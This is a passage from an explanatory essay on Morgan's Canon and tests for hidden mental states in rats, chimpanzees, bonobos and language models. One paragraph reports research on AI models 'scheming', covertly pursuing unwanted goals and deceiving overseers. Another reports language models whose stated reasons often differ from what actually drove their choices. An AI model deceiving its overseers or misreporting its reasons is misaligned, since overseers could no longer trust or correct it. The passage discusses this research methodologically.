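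The conclusion seems to go further than the premises support. If faculties vary freely, an animal may equally have or lack the higher one, and Morgan's diagram shows an animal that exceeds humans in the lowest faculty. Philosophers have generally thought that this flaw defeats the argument, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. They find that Morgan also assumes that an organism with a higher faculty must have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. With these assumptions added, the argument can run as follows.

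1. Any animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one.
2. The higher faculty therefore evolved in animals that already had the lower one.
3. It evolved only if it let them do something useful that the lower one did not.
4. If the lower faculty is enough for a certain action, that action is not the new advantage.
5. The action is therefore no reason to think that the higher faculty evolved in this animal.

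The first assumption alone supports only Sober's razor of silence, since it makes the lower faculty at least as probable as the higher one. The second assumption can support a stronger conclusion. If the lower faculty is enough for everything an animal does, the higher one would have brought no advantage, so it probably never evolved.

The strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked. Suppose an observer initially thinks a species is equally likely to have or lack the higher faculty. If the species has it, a long study of its natural life would have an 80 per cent chance of revealing a use for it. If the study finds none, the probability of the higher faculty falls from one half to one sixth (0.5 × 0.2 divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1). After a brief study with only a 10 per cent chance of finding such a use, the probability would fall only to about 47 per cent. The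 canon is a rule about single actions, and observing one ambiguous action is closer to the brief study than to the long one.

Both assumptions also have exceptions. The first holds for thinking about one's own thoughts, which requires having thoughts, but a wasp could have beliefs about her burrow without also having a mechanism by which a cricket at the entrance triggers a visit. Even when an animal has both faculties, the fact that the lower one could have produced an action doesn't show that it did. The second assumption excludes faculties that arose as by-products of something else, and step 4 leaves out the possibility that the higher faculty does the same job faster or more reliably. Clatterbuck and Sober set out to locate the argument within Morgan's thinking, not to defend it. I think the argument is valid, but it applies to fewer cases than the canon covers.

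### What the modern readings ask of an observer

Psychologists who use the canon today seldom rely on Morgan's argument, and they interpret the canon differently. They differ most over what to do when the evidence fits both explanations, as it would for someone who saw only Tony's finished trick.

| Reading of the canon | What someone who saw only the finished trick should do |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | Accept for now that Tony learned by association, as the less sophisticated process |
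| Guard against anthropomorphism | Distrust the idea that Tony understands latches, because it comes from imagining a person at the gate |
| Burden of proof | Accept neither explanation yet, and accept understanding only after ruling out association |
| Null hypothesis | Test the assumption that Tony learned by association, and keep it unless the results would be very improbable if it were true |

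According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, parsimony is the dominant reading. It inherits the problem that "simpler" has several meanings.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human psychological traits to other animals. Some early twentieth-century behaviourists used the canon to rule out all talk of animals' mental states. Fitzpatrick rejects this use because it assumes without evidence that only humans have such states. It would also have ruled out Morgan's own method. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, stresses that Morgan thought psychologists could interpret animals only by analogy with their own minds. Morgan compared psychologists to a chronometer that tries to explain other timepieces from its knowledge of its own works. It would suppose that every clock has a mainspring and never think of a pendulum. The chronometer overestimates how similar other clocks are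 to itself, not how sophisticated they are, so guarding against anthropomorphism would not always favour the lower explanation.

The burden-of-proof reading is more modest, because it lets an observer withhold judgement. Fitzpatrick finds both versions in Morgan, who sometimes used the canon to defend a lower explanation and sometimes only to hold back from a higher one. Devin Curry similarly argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (2023) that Morgan only wanted researchers not to accept their default interpretation until they had dealt with fair alternatives.

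The null-hypothesis reading draws on statistics, where a null hypothesis is usually the assumption that there is no effect, and researchers reject it only if their data would be improbable under it. Failing to reject it is often weak evidence that it is true. Suppose an animal chooses between two boxes twenty times. By the usual 5 per cent standard, researchers reject the hypothesis that it is guessing only if it chooses correctly at least fifteen times. An animal whose true success rate is 65 per cent would reach fifteen in only about a quarter of such experiments. In the rest, anyone who treated the null hypothesis as established would wrongly conclude that the animal was guessing.

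The philosophers William Bausman and Marta Halina raised a further difficulty in 2018. Guessing is a real null hypothesis that makes a definite prediction of 50 per cent correct. "The animal learned by association" is a claim about a cause, and an animal that learned this way will usually do better than chance too. So rejecting chance does not favour understanding over association. Association needs its own predictions, like any other explanation, and calling it the null hypothesis gives it protection that the statistics do not justify.

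### Objections to favouring the lower process

To apply the canon, an observer has to know which process is lower. In 1883 Morgan's friend George Romanes, a naturalist and protégé of Darwin, published a chart of mental evolution that ranked the products of intellectual development. He put molluscs at level 8, with the simplest form of association, and tool use at level 16, with monkeys and elephants as examples. Morgan doubted that an independent observer would fully endorse anyone else's scale. He later gave a reason for doubt when, as the editorial *Morgan's ghosts* (2025) recalls, he marvelled at a digger wasp that picked up a pebble in her jaws and used it as a hammer.

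Thomas takes "higher" in Morgan to mean more recently evolved. Nearly all vertebrates can learn by association, and so can honeybees and cuttlefish, which suggests that such learning is old. An instinct found in one genus of wasps is presumably much younger and would count as higher, so the canon would unexpectedly favour flexible learning over a special-purpose instinct as an explanation. Most researchers now rank processes by sophistication instead. That ranking is also disputable, since the psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that ordinary conditioning experiments make better sense if animals store and compute with information about times and rates. If he is right, conditioning is more sophisticated than its use as the standard example of a low-level process implies.

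A second objection, made by Fitzpatrick, is that a rule favouring lower explanations makes under-attribution more common. Supporters usually defend the canon as a counterweight to the human habit of seeing human-like thought everywhere, but Fitzpatrick replies that under-attribution is an error too. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, without much direct evidence that it could. An explanation accepted by default also escapes scrutiny. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" to invent a possible lower explanation and then conclude, without testing it, that the higher process is absent.

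Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism. Researchers should not endorse an explanation if the evidence gives them no reason to prefer it to a rival, whether the rival is higher or lower. The passer-by who saw Tony lift the latch would then suspend judgement, while Morgan, who had watched Tony learn to do it, could accept an explanation by association. Evidence includes what researchers already know about the species, so the two rules give different answers mainly when neither that knowledge nor the experiment favours one explanation. In those cases Fitzpatrick seems to be right, because the only reason left to prefer the lower process is its position on a scale that nobody has agreed on.

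In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner also criticised researchers for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human thought, a practice he named "anthropofabulation". They ask whether an animal succeeded through real understanding or mere sensitivity to cues, without asking how people manage the same task. Buckner recommends David Hume's rule that a mental operation common to humans and animals should be explained the same way in both.

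Hobhouse had made much the same complaint to Morgan, using the example of a latch. People say that a horse that learns to lift a latch does not reason, because it has merely found out what works, but that a man does reason when he shows a child how pressing at one point lifts the latch at another. Yet a physicist could point out that the man knows nothing of the principle of the lever, and a metaphysician could find fault with the physicist. Morgan answered that the horse showed no analysis of the latch at all, so the question was not how much analysis counts as reasoning. He could cite Hobhouse's own experiments, in which a dog and an elephant learned to push back a bolt but neither seemed to grasp that the bolt had to clear the staple.

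That answer works for the bolt, but it does not refute Buckner's point, because most people who open a gate every day are not analysing it either. A fair test would compare Tony with a person who opens a familiar gate out of habit, and then look at what each does when the latch sticks or someone turns it upside down.

### What defenders and practitioners say

*The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (Karin-D'Arcy, 2005) defends the canon as a guide that still matters. In a passage that Fitzpatrick quotes, Karin-D'Arcy argues that following the canon makes researchers "dig deeper" when they design experiments. Fitzpatrick agrees that researchers should dig deeper, but asks why only those who favour higher explanations should have to.

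A more limited defence relies on what researchers already know about a species. If they know that it learns by association, it makes sense to test that explanation first, because nobody disputes that the species has the process. Sara Shettleworth similarly favours starting from processes that are known to be widespread. This is sensible advice about what to test first, and researchers can follow it while suspending judgement until the tests are done. It does not support the lower explanation when nobody has established that the species has the lower process, or when that process may not apply to the task.

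In 2012 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes defended associative learning, not the canon, although she is often cited on this side. She warned against two mistakes. "Association-blindness" is the failure to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour, even though it occurs in a great many species and shapes much of what humans do. "Simple-mindedness" is the assumption that an associative explanation should be preferred whenever one is available, which Heyes thought Morgan and his successors had failed to justify. She proposed stating both explanations in enough detail that they predict different results, and then running the experiment. She and Fitzpatrick disagree more about emphasis than about method.

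Much of this criticism rests on assumptions about how comparative psychologists use the canon, and until recently few people had asked them. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021), 38.6 per cent of 210 researchers agreed somewhat, and 31.9 per cent agreed strongly, that the canon is important to consider when interpreting results. Sixteen of the survey's free comments on bias qualified or criticised the canon. One researcher wrote that it often increases bias, and that the evolutionary tree is frequently a better guide.

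In 2025, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues published a largely qualitative survey of over 200 comparative psychologists on how they understand the canon. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most take it to be a principle of parsimony, a reading Morgan disowned. But they do not seem to use it to separate associative from cognitive processes, although the published debate often assumes that they do. Some of the philosophers' criticism may therefore address a rule that few working scientists follow. However, questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of how researchers interpret their own data, since someone can endorse open-mindedness and still treat association as the default.

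### Clever Hans and the talking apes

The usual example of why the canon is needed is Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap out numbers printed on cards, he was right 98 per cent of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8 per cent of the time if not. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst found that, without realising it, questioners bent forward slightly when they expected Hans to start tapping and straightened up when he reached the right number.

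Von Osten had accepted the higher explanation, that Hans could count, without testing an alternative. Pfungst refuted him by finding a condition in which counting and cue-reading predict very different results, not by preferring the lower explanation. If the commission had applied the canon in 1904, it could have declared that Hans couldn't count, but it would have had no idea how he got his answers. Hans's real ability to read cues was also remarkable, and nobody had set out to teach it to him.

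Researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s met the same problem. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language and at first thought that Nim was combining signs into sentences. In 1979 he reported that he no longer believed this, because videotapes showed that Nim often repeated what his teacher had just signed. Many scientists then dismissed the whole field. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues published a test of Kanzi, a bonobo, on 660 spoken requests, most of them new to him, such as putting one named object in another. In many trials the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror so that Kanzi could not pick up the kind of cue Hans had used. Kanzi carried out 72 per cent of the requests correctly, against 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. How much grammar he understood is still disputed,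 but imitation of a teacher's signs could not explain this result, so Nim's failure did not settle what other apes could understand.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this history with research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not want. They argued that some of this research repeats the errors of the ape-language projects: it relies on striking anecdotes, describes behaviour in human terms and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. For example, a model that deceives its overseers after researchers have told it to pursue a goal at all costs may only be following the instruction.

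Some of the experiments did check this. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, repeated some of their 2024 tests without the strongly worded instruction and still saw occasional scheming. This doesn't settle whether the models had goals of their own, because a language model might also be reproducing stories about scheming machines from its training text. But imitation, like hidden goals, can be used to explain any transcript. Someone who uses it that way repeats the sceptics' mistake about apes, unless they also say what a merely imitating system would not do. As with Hans, researchers need a condition in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. For instance, they could change whether deception would actually serve the supposed goal while keeping everything that might prompt the familiar story.

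## Testing whether one hidden state links many situations to many responses

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to measure several responses in several situations. The American psychologist Neal Miller gave the classic example in 1959. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. A thirsty rat presses a bar faster to get water, drinks more of it, and keeps drinking even when the experimenter adds a lot of bitter quinine. The explanation needs nine links if each of the three causes acts separately on each of the three responses, but only six if the causes all act on one inner state, thirst, which then acts on all three responses. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable.

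With n causes and m responses, there are n × m separate links, or n + m links through one state. The saving is:

n × m − (n + m) = (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1

If ten causes each link directly to ten responses, the explanation has 100 links. Linking them through one inner state takes 20, which is 80 fewer. With two causes and two responses, both explanations have four links, so the inner state doesn't reduce the number. With only one response, the inner state makes the explanation longer. For example, three causes have three direct links to the response but four links through a state.

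The count does not show that rats have such a state, because the simpler explanation still has to fit the facts. Miller already knew of a case where it did not. In 1950, he and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but worked less hard to get it and were more easily put off by quinine. A single state of hunger cannot explain all three results, because the first implies more hunger and the other two imply less.

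### What a single state predicts

Suppose that thirst is a quantity and that each response rises in proportion to it. Let a₁ be the amount by which a day without water raises thirst, and a₂ the amount by which a salt injection raises it. Let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts by which bar-pressing and drinking rise with each unit of thirst. The four effects are then:

| | Bar-pressing | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
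| Day without water | a₁ × b₁ | a₁ × b₂ |
| Salt injection | a₂ × b₁ | a₂ × b₂ |

In both columns, the first effect divided by the second is a₁/a₂. So if a day without water adds 20 presses a minute and 10 millilitres of drinking, and the injection adds 10 presses a minute, the injection must also add 5 millilitres of drinking. With separate links, it could add any amount.

This prediction holds even with two causes and two responses, where there are four links with or without the shared state. The unit of thirst is arbitrary, so doubling both a's and halving both b's would change nothing observable. The four links through the state therefore contain only three independent quantities, while four separate links contain four. In general, a single state of this kind imposes (n − 1)(m − 1) restrictions on the results, or four in Miller's example.

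Real responses may not rise in proportion to thirst, but a similar test still works. Researchers could adjust the dose of salt until the injected rats press the bar as fast as rats that have gone a day without water. If pressing depends only on thirst and always rises with it, the two groups are equally thirsty, so they should also drink the same amount and tolerate the same amount of quinine.

A different prediction concerns what happens when the causes stay the same. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober proposed a way to test a model with intervening variables against one without them. The test relies on the fact that two effects of a common cause tend to occur together, but are no longer correlated once that cause is held fixed. Sober describes this by saying that the cause "screens off" each effect from the other.

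Imagine a chimpanzee that faces the same doubtful situation many times. On half the occasions it enters a state of treating its rival as able to see some food. In that state it has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the food and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of moving quietly. Otherwise each chance is 10 per cent. Overall, each response occurs half the time. If separate links with independent chance variation produced them, both would occur together on 25 per cent of occasions (0.5 × 0.5). Through the shared state, they occur together on 41 per cent:

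0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

The formula for the excess is q(1 − q)(p₁ − r₁)(p₂ − r₂), where q is the probability of being in the state, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two responses in that state, and r₁ and r₂ are their probabilities otherwise. In the example, it gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, the difference between 41 and 25 per cent. The excess is zero if q is 0 or 1, so the test cannot detect the state in a situation that always or never produces it. Researchers must therefore use situations that produce the state only some of the time, and record at least two responses on each occasion.

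Researchers also have to rule out other reasons for a correlation. An excited animal might do more of everything, so they should include a response that excitement would affect but the supposed state would not. One response may also cause the other, as when drinking makes a rat less willing to work for water. It is then better to measure the responses in separate sessions and check whether the effects are in proportion.

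Learning experiments can also test for a shared state. If a single thirst state affects bar-pressing, drinking and tolerance of quinine, a new signal that comes to make a rat thirsty should immediately affect all three, even if the rat learned about the signal while doing only one of them. With separate links, the rat would have to learn each response to the signal separately. Sober's two applications are a conditioning experiment of roughly this kind, in which training leads to response generalisation, and the question of whether chimpanzees understand other minds.

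In a chapter on causal models of mind-reading, Clatterbuck argues that model selection methods such as the Akaike criterion show the advantages of a model with intervening variables but do not provide a way to test for those variables. The correlations above help to provide such a test, but they show only that a shared state exists. That state need not be a belief, since thirst also passes Miller's test. To show that a state is a belief, researchers also need evidence about what it represents.

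### Whether chimpanzees know what others see

In the 1990s the psychologist Andrew Whiten applied Miller's diagram to mind-reading. A chimpanzee might see a rival watch someone hide food, see the rival hide it, or see the rival glance at the hiding place. It might respond by hurrying to the food, avoiding it or leading the rival elsewhere. The chimpanzee could connect all these situations and responses through one variable, a state that represents the rival as knowing where the food is, instead of learning a separate link for each combination. For Whiten, using such a variable is what it means for an animal without language to recognise a mental state.

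The best-known evidence comes from the food competitions that Hare, Call and colleagues ran in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). Subordinate chimpanzees preferred food that an opaque barrier hid from their dominant rival. The experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start, so it had to choose before seeing where the dominant was going (Call, 2001). The head start rules out one simple explanation, that the subordinate just goes wherever the dominant does not.

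Other researchers did not always get the same result. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007), Braeuer, Call and Tomasello replicated the finding but showed that it depended on the space in which the animals competed. They suggested that the spacing changes how intensely the animals compete, and so which strategy the subordinate uses. That could explain the conflicting results, but it also means that a failure in one layout is weak evidence against the ability.

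Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that no experiment of this type could show that chimpanzees think about seeing. Their objection is the logical problem again, because the chimpanzees' behaviour can always be explained equally well by a belief about what rivals see or by a rule that rivals go for food when there is a clear line between the food and their eyes.

Whiten's argument is a good reply to explanations that rely on a long list of separate rules. The Open University's *Chimpanzees' understanding of perception and knowledge* reports that Josep Call and Michael Tomasello made a similar case in 2008. They accepted that rules about behaviour might explain any one food competition study, but thought that all the studies together were strong evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing and knowing. One of these studies, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare,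 Call and Tomasello, 2001), was a follow-up that varied whether the dominant chimpanzee had watched the food being hidden.

However, most of these studies varied the situation and measured much the same response, which was whether the subordinate went for a particular piece of food. By Miller's count, a hidden state never reduces the number of links if there is only one response, however many situations are added. Sober's mind-reading model had fewer parameters only because he assumed that the circumstances determine what the chimpanzee believes, so the links into the state added no parameters. The case for one state needs other responses too. Hare and colleagues (2006) tested one of these, whether chimpanzees hide their approach to food from a human competitor. But experimenters measured the two responses in separate studies, so nobody knows whether they rise and fall together in the same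 animal.

The reply also does not answer the strongest form of the objection. "There is a clear line from its eyes to the food" could be a single state that sums up many situations and guides many responses. Such a state would produce all the same correlations as a belief about seeing. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find a situation in which they would differ.

One possibility is to test other senses, since a chimpanzee that represents what its rival knows should respond to what the rival hears as well as what it sees. In *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello adapted the food competition to sound, and the chimpanzees failed. Yet Foster, in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Factive Mindreading* (2026), cites other experiments in which apes and monkeys did respond to what a competitor could hear. Ring-tailed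 lemurs have so far responded only to what a competitor could see. Foster argues that evolution would first produce several narrow abilities to track knowledge, each suited to a particular problem. For example, a scrub jay that moves its food after another bird has seen where it was hidden needs to track where that bird thinks the food is, but not whether that bird understands causes. If Foster is right, an animal may have several intervening variables where Whiten posited one.

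### Barriers that look the same from outside

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to meet the objection about visible facts, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look alike from outside except for the colour of the rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put on one pair each, and the chimpanzee can beg from either person. It has never watched anyone act while wearing the goggles, so it cannot have learned a rule connecting rim colour with people's behaviour. If it begs from the person who can see, it must have used its own experience of wearing the goggles.

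Vonk and Povinelli reported in 2011 that chimpanzees failed a version of the test with buckets that had opaque or see-through visors. Human infants passed a similar test at 18 months. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let the infants try either an ordinary blindfold or one that looked opaque but that they could see through. Infants who had tried the see-through blindfold followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than the others did.

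In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) first tried the infants' test on 25 chimpanzees, with face masks instead of blindfolds. The chimpanzees experienced one mask as opaque and another as see-through, and then watched a masked experimenter turn towards one of two toys. They looked at the correct toy on about 60 per cent of trials and at the wrong one on about 33 per cent, whichever mask they had experienced.

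In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while an experimenter sat opposite. If she could see a chimpanzee's hand in a box, she pulled the food away. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid of black fly screen, which the experimenter could always see through but the chimpanzees could see through only when it was open. When the lids were closed, a coloured frame showed the chimpanzees which was which.

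The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time. This was significantly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but that is only one or two extra correct choices per animal over 24 trials. They did just as well when the second lid was plainly transparent, and showed no preference when the experimenter left the room. Because choosing the opaque box earned them food, they could have learned during the test which frame to prefer, but their choices did not improve over the trials.

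This result makes it unlikely that the chimpanzees relied on a rule learned from watching others with the lids, but Karg and colleagues recognise that it doesn't fully answer Povinelli and Vonk. A chimpanzee could learn that the screen does not block a line of sight, and then avoid food with an unblocked line to the experimenter's eyes. Karg and colleagues reply that the screen looked opaque at the moment of choice, so the chimpanzee might have to imagine it from the experimenter's side. But the chimpanzee could instead remember that the lid with the green frame can be seen through, without any idea of the experimenter's experience.

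The two experiments also bear on whether a single state, representing what the experimenter could see, guided both gaze-following and stealing. All but one of the chimpanzees in the second experiment had taken part in the first. If one state guided both responses, experience with the barriers should have affected both. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze-following was unaffected because it is too automatic for such a state to influence. That is plausible, but the state, if chimpanzees have it, would then have fewer uses than one would expect from Whiten's diagram. The masks and lids also differed, so a fairer comparison would measure both responses with the same barrier.

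*Great apes understand others' point of view* (BBC Science Focus) describes another study, which measured where apes look. Different groups of apes first learned that a barrier was either opaque or see-through, though both kinds looked identical from a distance. They then watched a film in which a person saw someone hide an object in a box, and went behind such a barrier while the object was taken away. When the person came back to search, apes that had learned the barrier was opaque spent more time looking at the box where the object had been. They seemed to expect the person to search there, because the person could not have seen the object being removed. Where the apes looked is a second response that depends on their own experience of a barrier, although a rule about blocked lines of sight could still explain it.

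### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

In most of these experiments, the apes avoided food that a competitor knew about. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, would also help someone who lacked information. An assistant hid food under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. A partner sat opposite the bonobo, behind a barrier that was either opaque or had a window. After the assistant removed the barrier, the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was, before choosing a cup. The bonobo received the food if the partner found it.

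Each bonobo had 24 trials with each barrier. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high when the partner had not seen the food being hidden (95 per cent interval about 1.5 to 8.3), and the bonobos pointed sooner. When they pointed, they chose the right cup far more often than chance. Nyota also pointed more when an ignorant partner was present than when nobody was there, so he was not simply reaching for the food.

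The study tested only three bonobos, so it shows what some bonobos can do but can't establish what is typical of the species. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, called it a "valuable contribution" in comments to Michigan Public (2025), but noted that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect, which leaves some doubt about the third. The two measures, how often and how quickly the bonobos pointed, are also not fully independent. Townrow and Krupenye assigned the longest possible response time to trials in which a bonobo did not point, so a bonobo that pointed less often would automatically have a slower average.

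Royka and Santos (2025) argue in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* that the bonobos could have succeeded without thinking of their partner as ignorant. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window, with the key lying just outside. The prisoner doesn't know what the stranger knows, but would still bang on the window and point at the key. Similarly, a bonobo might predict that a partner who saw the food being hidden will find it, but make no prediction about a partner who didn't see. It would then point for the partner who didn't see, to be safe.

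Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests an even simpler explanation. Before the test, the bonobos learned that a partner who had watched the hiding would give them the food whether or not they pointed. The window trials were nearly the same as this training, so the bonobos may have carried on not pointing. With the opaque barrier, a bonobo that did not point got food on only about a third of trials, which gave it a reason to point. Tauzin and colleagues had earlier tested more apes on a task the apes had not practised, and found that they did not adjust their pointing to what their partner knew.

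Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test. They also note that the bonobos seldom pointed during training, so pointing was not just their usual behaviour. But the partner always saw the hiding in training, so all three explanations predict little pointing then. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos*, they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the dungeon explanation, but they still prefer their own because other studies suggest that apes can track false beliefs.

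Royka and Santos propose testing further responses. A bonobo that represents its partner as ignorant should expect the partner to look for information, and should be surprised if the partner finds food at the first try among fifty hiding places. A bonobo with no view about its partner's knowledge would have no reason for either reaction. If the same bonobo pointed more on trials when it showed these expectations than on trials when it did not, this would be evidence that one state produces all three responses. That pattern would be much harder to explain by a habit of pointing when a barrier has no window.

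### One degree of belief behind a language model's answers

Researchers can measure many responses more easily in a language model than in an ape. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a model answers many questions about the same case. In 500 cases from each of three domains, the model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

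For each case, they asked the model 16 questions. In three, it had to say how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For example, they might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, tell it that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy person, or offer it a bet that would gain nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 10 per cent. A consistent decision-maker that aims only for the best average result would therefore answer all three alike.

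A single number can fit anything if the rules for reading it are flexible enough. The first digit could stand for the answer to the first question, the second digit for the answer to the second, and so on. Smolin and Wilder prevent this with several restrictions. They assume that once the degree of belief, z, is fixed, the answers vary independently, so z has to account for every correlation between them. They also require that a higher z always makes a "yes" more likely, using a simple formula for each decision:

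log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z, with β greater than 0

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. For each question, α determines how high z must be before "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and β determines how sharply the answers change around that point. The numerical probability that the model gives must match z on average, which ties z to an ordinary probability scale.

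Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, barely improved the predictions.

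In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to kinds of question they had not used for fitting the method. They fitted it on two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the third, using only the threshold implied by the instructions. They then did the same across the three domains, and finally combined both tests. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate, explaining roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, they became much worse. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Their answers still rose with a common number, but the scale seemed to differ between types of question.

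If a single state mediates the answers, one number should do as well as two, and it does. But sixteen separate mechanisms that all responded to a patient's age and blood pressure would also give answers that are correlated across patients. The result is still some evidence against separate mechanisms, because they could weigh these facts differently, and one number might then do worse than two. A stronger test would hold the case fixed, as in Sober's procedure.

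Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments comes close to this. They had two models reason about the same case several times without committing to a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked the questions separately. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning came before. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. The answers therefore vary together even within a single case, but the common cause is at least partly the text that the model reads before each answer, and not necessarily a hidden state that lasts from one question to the next. For Dennett, this would hardly matter, since describing the model as having beliefs predicts new behaviour. Anyone who thinks beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour would want to know what happens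 inside the model when it reads the text.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared two responses that should agree if a model's reasons guide its choices. They asked models to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Every pair involved a trade-off. They used earlier choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices on new problems. But the attribute the model named had the largest estimated influence only 61.0 per cent of the time.

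When two attributes had nearly equal influence, the model named a different attribute from the one with the largest estimated influence in 42 per cent of cases, but when one clearly dominated, this fell to 11 per cent. Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 mismatches in which they could remove either attribute from the problem. In those cases, the estimate was usually a better guide to the choice than the model's own explanation. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated influence changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of them, while removing the one the model had named changed it in only 36.0 per cent.

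Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", a stable pattern in choices to which the model has only limited verbal access. Their method links four visible attributes directly to one response, so it doesn't need a hidden state, and by Miller's count adding one would not reduce the number of links. Agreement between the models' choices and explanations could have supported a shared state, but it was only partial. This need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's result, because their questions all concerned the probability of one event, whereas Freedman and Toni asked models what had driven a choice, which people also often get wrong. The models also differed. Freedman and Toni tested small ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence increases with capability. Asking the same strong model both sets of questions would show whether its explanations are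 as predictable as its bets.

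## Testing whether information is used for many purposes: Stich's criterion

Thirst links many causes to many responses, but the responses all concern water, whereas a belief can serve almost any purpose. Someone who believes that the village well has dried up may bring water from home, put off planting, sell a field or warn a neighbour, depending on what else they believe and want. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave this breadth of use as one of two features that distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information. He called these other states, which help to cause beliefs, subdoxastic (from the Greek *doxa*, "opinion").

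### Three states that help to cause beliefs

After hearing a few examples, most people can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones very consistently, even if they have never studied grammar and cannot say how they do it. Some mechanism must lead from hearing the sentence to the judgement, and Stich thinks it plausibly uses stored information about grammar. The states that store this information are subdoxastic. For the sake of argument, he assumes that they store explicit rules, though he suspects that they don't.

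Another case is depth perception, in which the visual system uses slight differences between the two eyes' images. Bela Julesz isolated this cue with random patterns of black and white dots. People saw no depth when both eyes received the same pattern, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of or behind the other dots, depending on the direction of the shift. Viewers believed that some dots looked nearer but couldn't say why. Some state they were unaware of must have registered how far apart the matching dots fell on the two retinas.

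In the third case, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph. They could not explain their preference, and most could not point to any difference between the photographs. Something in each man had registered the size of the pupils and helped cause his belief about her looks.

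### Conscious access and inferential integration

Stich's first mark of belief is conscious access. If a normal adult believes something and is willing to answer honestly, she will generally say so when asked. Even if she is paralysed or wants to lie, the question will usually make her aware of what she believes. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by supposing that some mechanism blocks the usual access to them. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by their nature cannot become conscious.

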